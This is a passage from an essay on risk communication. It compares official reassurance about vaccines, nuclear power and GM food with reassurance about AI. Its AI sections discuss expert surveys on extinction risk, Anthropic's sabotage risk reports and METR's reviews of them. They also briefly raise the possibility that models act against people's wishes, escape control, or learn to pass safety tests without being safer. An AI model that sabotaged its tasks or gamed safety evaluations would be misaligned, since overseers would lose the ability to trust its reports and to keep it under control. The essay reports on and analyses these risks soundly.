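After studies like this, many communicators worried that correcting a myth would strengthen it. Most attempts to find this effect have failed. Nyhan and Reifler had found that a correction about the flu vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated among people worried about side effects. When the political scientist Kathryn Haglin repeated their experiment in 2017, she found no such fall. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of false statements by American politicians. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), they found no backfire on any issue among liberals,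 moderates or conservatives, and corrections improved conservatives' factual beliefs on 83 per cent of issues.

Vaccination gives a closer test than politicians' statements. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano and colleagues, 2017), an experiment with 120 people, found that setting vaccine myths beside the facts increased belief in the myths a week later. One explanation was that the myths had become familiar, so people might remember the claim and forget that it was false. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain and added a group that saw only the myths, each labelled as false. This format ought to have been the most likely to backfire.

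None of the messages, including the pictures of sick children, increased misconceptions or hesitancy compared with unrelated health leaflets, either immediately or a week later. The list of myths and facts initially reduced worry about side effects and belief in a link with autism, but after a week neither difference was significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. None of the messages changed hesitancy, so more accurate beliefs again did not make people more willing to vaccinate.

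Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire among the third of participants with the strongest anti-vaccine views, the group most like Nyhan's reluctant parents. But this group had only about 25 people per message, enough to detect only a very large effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general backfire, but weak evidence about the most sceptical people.

Two further studies tested messages on parents in Vermont, some of whose children were overdue for vaccines, and used the state's immunisation registry to track vaccinations over the following months. The messages had no measurable effect on attitudes or vaccination, either helpful or harmful.

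Other trials have found benefits. In the Netherlands, *A media intervention applying debunking versus non-debunking content to combat vaccine misinformation* showed older people one of two videos. Those whose video debunked myths had 2.44 times the odds of rejecting the claim that vaccines cause autism, and they saw the government as slightly more open. Betsch, whose earlier experiments had found that strong denials of risk did worse than weak ones, later ran six experiments with Philipp Schmid on how to answer people who deny the science on vaccines and climate change. The British Psychological Society reports that listening to a denier damaged attitudes and intentions, that rebuttals reduced the damage, and that Schmid and Betsch found no significant backfire effect.

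In a 2020 review, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues proposed explanations for why early studies found backfire even though it is uncommon. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study on climate messages, summarises them. Most studies that found backfire measured each belief with a single question, and people answer single questions inconsistently. Participants may also guess the purpose of the study and answer accordingly.

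People's answers can change without any message about vaccines. In the British replication, 20 per cent of the control group, who read nothing about vaccines, gave answers closer to the myths immediately after the intervention than before it, compared with 5 per cent of those who read the myths and facts. A researcher who looked only at individuals whose answers had worsened could therefore find "backfire" in any group, even one that had read no message.

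Swire-Thompson co-wrote both the review and the British replication, so they are not wholly independent, but similar results came from Haglin, from Wood and Porter, and from Schmid and Betsch. Most people who read a correction become somewhat better informed, though often no more willing to act. Corrections could still backfire among a sceptical minority, and an overconfident denial by a company that people distrust could still do harm. Tests of factual corrections didn't examine such denials.

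### Swine flu in America and MMR in Britain

Two national episodes show why uptake figures can't replace these experiments. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu virus. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. His message combined alarm with a remedy, as fear-appeal researchers favour.

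Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died shortly after their injections. Officials said the deaths were coincidental, and Ford had his injection in front of photographers. The officials were probably right. If 5 per cent of older people die each year, about 137 out of every million will die on an average day, so some will die on the day of their vaccination by chance.

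Then doctors began reporting cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. By then about 45 million people, or one in five Americans, had been vaccinated. Researchers later estimated the additional risk at about 1 case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean about 450 cases. The pandemic never came, so the vaccine had no benefit to offset this harm.

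An uptake of one in five doesn't show how much people distrusted officials' reassurance, because other factors could also have kept it low. The programme lasted only eleven weeks, and a dispute over manufacturers' legal liability had delayed its start. People also had less and less reason to be vaccinated as the autumn passed without an outbreak.

In Britain, officials were right to reassure the public about the MMR vaccine, which does not cause autism. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a possible link between the two. It described 12 children, whom Gounder calls "hand-picked", and had no control group. Over the next few years ministers and medical officers repeatedly said MMR was safe, and they declined to offer separate vaccines through the National Health Service. When journalists asked Tony Blair in 2001 whether his baby son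 had received the vaccine, he refused to say.

MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92 per cent in 1995–96 to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Jackson, Cheater and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Randomised cluster trial to support informed parental decision-making for the MMR vaccine* that the sharp decline had begun to level out but that uptake was still too low for population immunity, which for measles requires about 95 per cent. By 2013–14 uptake was back to about 93 per cent.

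Uptake fell during the years of reassurance, though four out of five children were still vaccinated at the lowest point. The reassurance didn't necessarily cause the fall. Newspapers and broadcasters were publicising Wakefield's claim at the same time, and uptake might have fallen further if officials had said nothing. Parents had also learned from the BSE Inquiry in 2000 that officials had wrongly reassured them about beef. That may have made them doubt a true statement about MMR, but the vaccination figures aren't enough to establish this. The recovery also has several possible causes, including large studies that found no link, *The Lancet*'s retraction of the paper in 2010, and a measles outbreak in Wales in 2013.

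### When an official source creates the doubt

The autism claim returned in 2025. According to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, the CDC changed its vaccine safety page on 19 November to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, had asked for the change.

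Robert Böhm, Betsch and colleagues tested the new text in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, April 2026). CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes the experiment. The researchers divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the CDC's earlier statement that there is no link, another read the new version, and the third read neither. The new version says that studies have not ruled out a contribution from infant vaccines and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

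People who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and showed more conspiratorial reasoning. The effects were similar across political parties.

This need not contradict Petersen and colleagues' finding that admitting drawbacks increased trust. The new CDC page presented a settled question as open rather than admitting a real drawback. It also accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, and the accusation alone could explain why readers trusted the CDC less. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) says that the study is no argument against openness about uncertainty, which should be in proportion to the evidence. By that standard, officials should mention the rare clots from the AstraZeneca vaccine but should not hint at a link between MMR and autism.

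The result also limits Betsch and Sachse's advice to prefer moderate wording, because "we have not ruled it out" made people more afraid even though it sounds more modest than "there is no link".

In April 2025, before the page changed, 63 per cent of American adults had heard the claim that MMR causes autism, and most adults were uncertain about it, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025). Uncertain people are easier to persuade in either direction than committed opponents, and an official page that casts doubt on the evidence can lead them towards believing the claim.

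Other health bodies kept to the earlier position, so Americans also had to decide which authority to believe. Shortly after the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults whose advice they would follow if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, disagreed about vaccines. TechTarget reports that 31 per cent of independents would follow the AMA and 18 per cent the CDC. Among Republicans, 32 per cent would accept neither's advice, compared with 23 per cent of independents and 8 per cent of Democrats.

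Trust in the CDC had already fallen, so the survey can't show how much the new page contributed. Kennedy's guidance often encourages people to decide about vaccines with their doctors, which may sound like candour. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this advice often leaves people to work through the research themselves, and that most lack the time and can easily end up misinformed.

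## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A parent who reads enough of the research on vaccines and autism will reach a settled answer, even if official advice confuses her at first, but someone who reads about AI takeover will find that leading researchers disagree. Lessons from one technology apply to another only where the conditions are similar. The table compares six of these conditions.

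| | Nuclear power | GM food | Vaccines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on safety | Split in the 1970s | Agree on approved foods | Agree on routine vaccines | Split on catastrophe |
| Evidence | Calculations, then decades of operation | Safety studies and decades of use | Trials and surveillance | Tests of current models |
| Who reassures | Industry and government | Industry and government | Health officials and doctors | Companies that also warn |
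| Personal experience | Rare | Common but often unnoticed | Occasional | Weekly for many people |
| Cost of false reassurance | Poor preparation for accidents | Undetected harm to health | Avoidable side effects | Possible loss of control |
| Cost of false alarm | More deaths from coal | Lost crops and cheaper food | Outbreaks of disease | Lost or delayed benefits |

### What experts agree on

Most scientists think that approved GM foods are safe and that vaccines don't cause autism, so when the public disagrees, a communicator can reasonably treat the gap as a misunderstanding. AI researchers have no similar consensus about the risk from AI. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean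 was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Since half of the answers were 5 per cent or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. People who put the risk at 2 per cent and people who put it at 25 per cent can therefore both find many researchers who agree with them.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect AI to threaten humanity's existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they used four wordings, and that the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one odd question produced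 the result, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four wordings mentioned extinction or something like it.

Researchers seem to mention other worries when nobody asks them about extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, describes a University College London survey with open-ended questions, in which the common worries were misinformation, job loss and surveillance. The 3 per cent in its title is a share of researchers, so it doesn't contradict the 5 per cent from AI Impacts, which is a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still name misinformation as the main worry.

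A newer study sounds more alarming than it is because it defines catastrophe broadly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's ratings and reasons so that they could revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a social harm on a similar scale. A wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone or involving a system that nobody could stop. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

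The experts in this study also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may choose to study a danger because they think it is serious. When all of them picked their top three concerns from the full list, no risk got more than 26.8 per cent. They agreed that AI could do great harm, but they agreed much less about which harms to worry about most.

Researchers might disagree less if they read more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. But *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traced disputes about extinction risk to their roots, found that 40 per cent of those roots were claims about cause and effect and 26 per cent were forecasts. Only 19 per cent were factual claims, although factual claims made up 39 per cent of the premises. Large studies could settle whether MMR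 causes autism because the children and the vaccine already existed, whereas no study can observe an AI system that developers may build in 2029.

Nuclear power in the early 1970s is the closest match to AI because scientists were arguing in public about whether reactors' emergency cooling would work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those reactors had already been built.

### Evidence with a short life

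Huang's claim that engineers can contain AI is partly about present models, and there is some outside evidence about those. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

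METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but was less impressed by Anthropic's safeguards and methods of detecting problems. It had also cited limited capability as one reason for agreeing with Anthropic about two earlier models (METR, 2025).

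This does support reassurance about the models of July 2026, but it won't last the way evidence about a vaccine does. Today's MMR vaccine is much the same as the one in earlier studies, so every year of surveillance adds to the case for it, whereas an argument from limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Skill at software isn't the same as the ability to escape control, but an argument that depends on models being weak needs checking often. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as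 fast as a year earlier.

METR has also distinguished between a risk being low and a company having shown that it is low. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Harold Lewis's group had taken a similar position on reactors in the 1970s, when it criticised the official safety study without concluding that reactors were dangerous.

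Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement either. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable motive, but the redactions still leave sceptical readers relying on trust.

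Measurement is a further problem. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing safety tests, a problem vaccine researchers don't face because a vaccine can't learn to do well in a trial.

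### Companies that both warn and reassure

AI executives have warned that their own products could be catastrophic for civilisation, whereas Monsanto gave shoppers no such warning about modified soya. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for restricting AI, quotes Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet Morris lists essays by both among the leading examples of Hype.

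One reading is that the warnings are honest and against the companies' interests, since they invite regulation and may frighten customers and recruits. In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei listed steps that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a delay to its Mythos model.

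The other reading is that warnings serve the companies' interests. The *Nature* editorial that *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions gives some support to this suspicion. The company had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show its models were safe enough, and had shared a draft bill with Congress that would override parts of state law. Amodei defended dropping the commitments as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

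Actions are better evidence than speeches of whether executives believe their own warnings, though neither shows whether the warnings are true. An executive can issue a warning without acting on it, but a company that delays a finished product gives up revenue, which it would be less likely to do if it thought the danger was only a marketing theme. Even such actions aren't conclusive. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other pressures forced some of them. An executive can also sincerely fear AI while benefiting from the impression that his products are powerful. He may keep building AI because he expects rivals to continue if he stops.

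September's Public First poll suggests that the public leans towards seeing AI leaders' warnings as sincere, though conservatives in Engagious' July focus groups found them unpersuasive. Pollsters don't appear to have asked whether people believe the same executives when they offer reassurance. An executive who has admitted a danger may sound more credible when he later says that a particular model is safe, or he may seem to be changing his story to suit the occasion. The nuclear and GM campaigns don't show which is more likely, because their sponsors rarely warned the public of danger.

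### Using AI every week

Many people use AI every week, so they can form opinions about it without relying on a company or a regulator. By contrast, hardly anyone operates a nuclear reactor, and shoppers can eat genetically modified soya for years without knowing it. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 polling column from the Foundation for American Innovation, reported that 42 per cent of American voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent expected it to be more harmful. Optimism was higher among the people who used AI most, though optimists may simply use it more. Voters also leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control, as one would expect if people judge AI by what it does at work.

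Familiarity could make a reassuring message easier to believe without making it better supported. Fukushima Daiichi had generated electricity for about forty years before the tsunami. A plant with a 7 per cent chance of a severe accident every year would get through forty years without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.93⁴⁰). People near such a plant would have felt safe, but their experience would have been weak evidence that they were. A user's thousand uneventful chats are even weaker evidence about loss of control, because the system Christiano fears is different from the one they used and more capable.

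The comparison is weaker for everyday failures, which AI users can observe themselves. A user who discovers that a chatbot has invented a legal case has direct evidence against the company's claim of reliability, whereas a shopper in 1998 had no way to test Monsanto's claims at home.

### The cost of being wrong

False reassurance and false alarm can both kill people. Japan's safety myth left towns without realistic evacuation plans, and the MMR scare left children unprotected against measles. Unfounded alarm about AI could lead people to reject useful medical or scientific systems. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars. She describes their safety records as better than human drivers', yet they have spread more slowly than companies predicted, partly because of public attitudes. She also warns that alarm could inspire violence and cites an attack on Altman's home in early 2026.

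The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people should weigh errors by their consequences. Emergency doctors keep many healthy patients under observation to avoid missing one heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22 per cent on the engineers' figure, compared with 0.025 per cent on the managers'.

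For AI the arithmetic is lopsided. Suppose that delaying a powerful system by a year would cost 10,000 lives through slower medical progress, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{10{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{800{,}000}$$

Critics call this reasoning *Pascal's mugging*, because anyone who describes a large enough disaster can use it to demand almost any precaution. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that a given precaution would help. A delay that let a less careful developer take the lead might not reduce the probability of disaster at all, in which case the 10,000 deaths would have had no benefit.

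Price's argument is also about what to do, and it does not justify overstating the danger. In 1976, health officials who feared another pandemic like that of 1918 had a strong reason to prepare for swine flu, even though they had no evidence that a pandemic was certain.

### Technologies that nobody remembers arguing about

Nuclear power, GM food and vaccines became standard cases because people fought over them, so they are a biased sample. Suppose companies say that 100 new technologies are safe, and the public accepts 90 of them without much fuss. Historians write about the other ten, and reassurance fails in eight of those. A reader of the histories would conclude that reassurance fails 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 8 per cent.

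Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, according to Price, and airlines seldom need to argue that it is safe. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and other dangerous industries combine compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability. Passengers may therefore be trusting this whole system rather than anything an airline tells them. Saeri and colleagues also note that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

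Genetic engineering is another example. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and American officials issued safety guidelines two years later. When Harvard planned a laboratory for this work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments while a board of local residents investigated. The board recommended allowing them with extra safeguards. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria, and patients accepted it with little of the opposition that modified soya later met. The scientists had both warned and reassured the public, as AI companies do now, but the pause and the outside control came before the product. Patients with diabetes also had much more to gain from the insulin than shoppers did from modified soya.

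Mobile phones spread with even less persuasion. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified their radiation as possibly carcinogenic, and people went on buying them. Later research has been mostly reassuring, but few users had waited for it. AI chatbots have also spread with little persuasion, because the person taking the risk gets the benefit at once.

Selection bias undermines any claim that reassurance usually fails. It weakens the evidence from the randomised vaccine experiments much less, because researchers chose the messages before they knew the results. The MMR scare, one of the three standard cases, was also not a failure, since most English children still had the vaccine when uptake was lowest.

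The sample also leaves out reassurance that persuaded people of something false. After several workers died making leaded petrol in 1924, its manufacturers insisted that motorists could use it safely, and in 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. Drivers bought it for decades while it polluted the air with lead and damaged children's brains, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. A pollster in 1950 would probably have found hardly anyone worried about it and, judging by that alone, would have counted the manufacturers' reassurance as a success.
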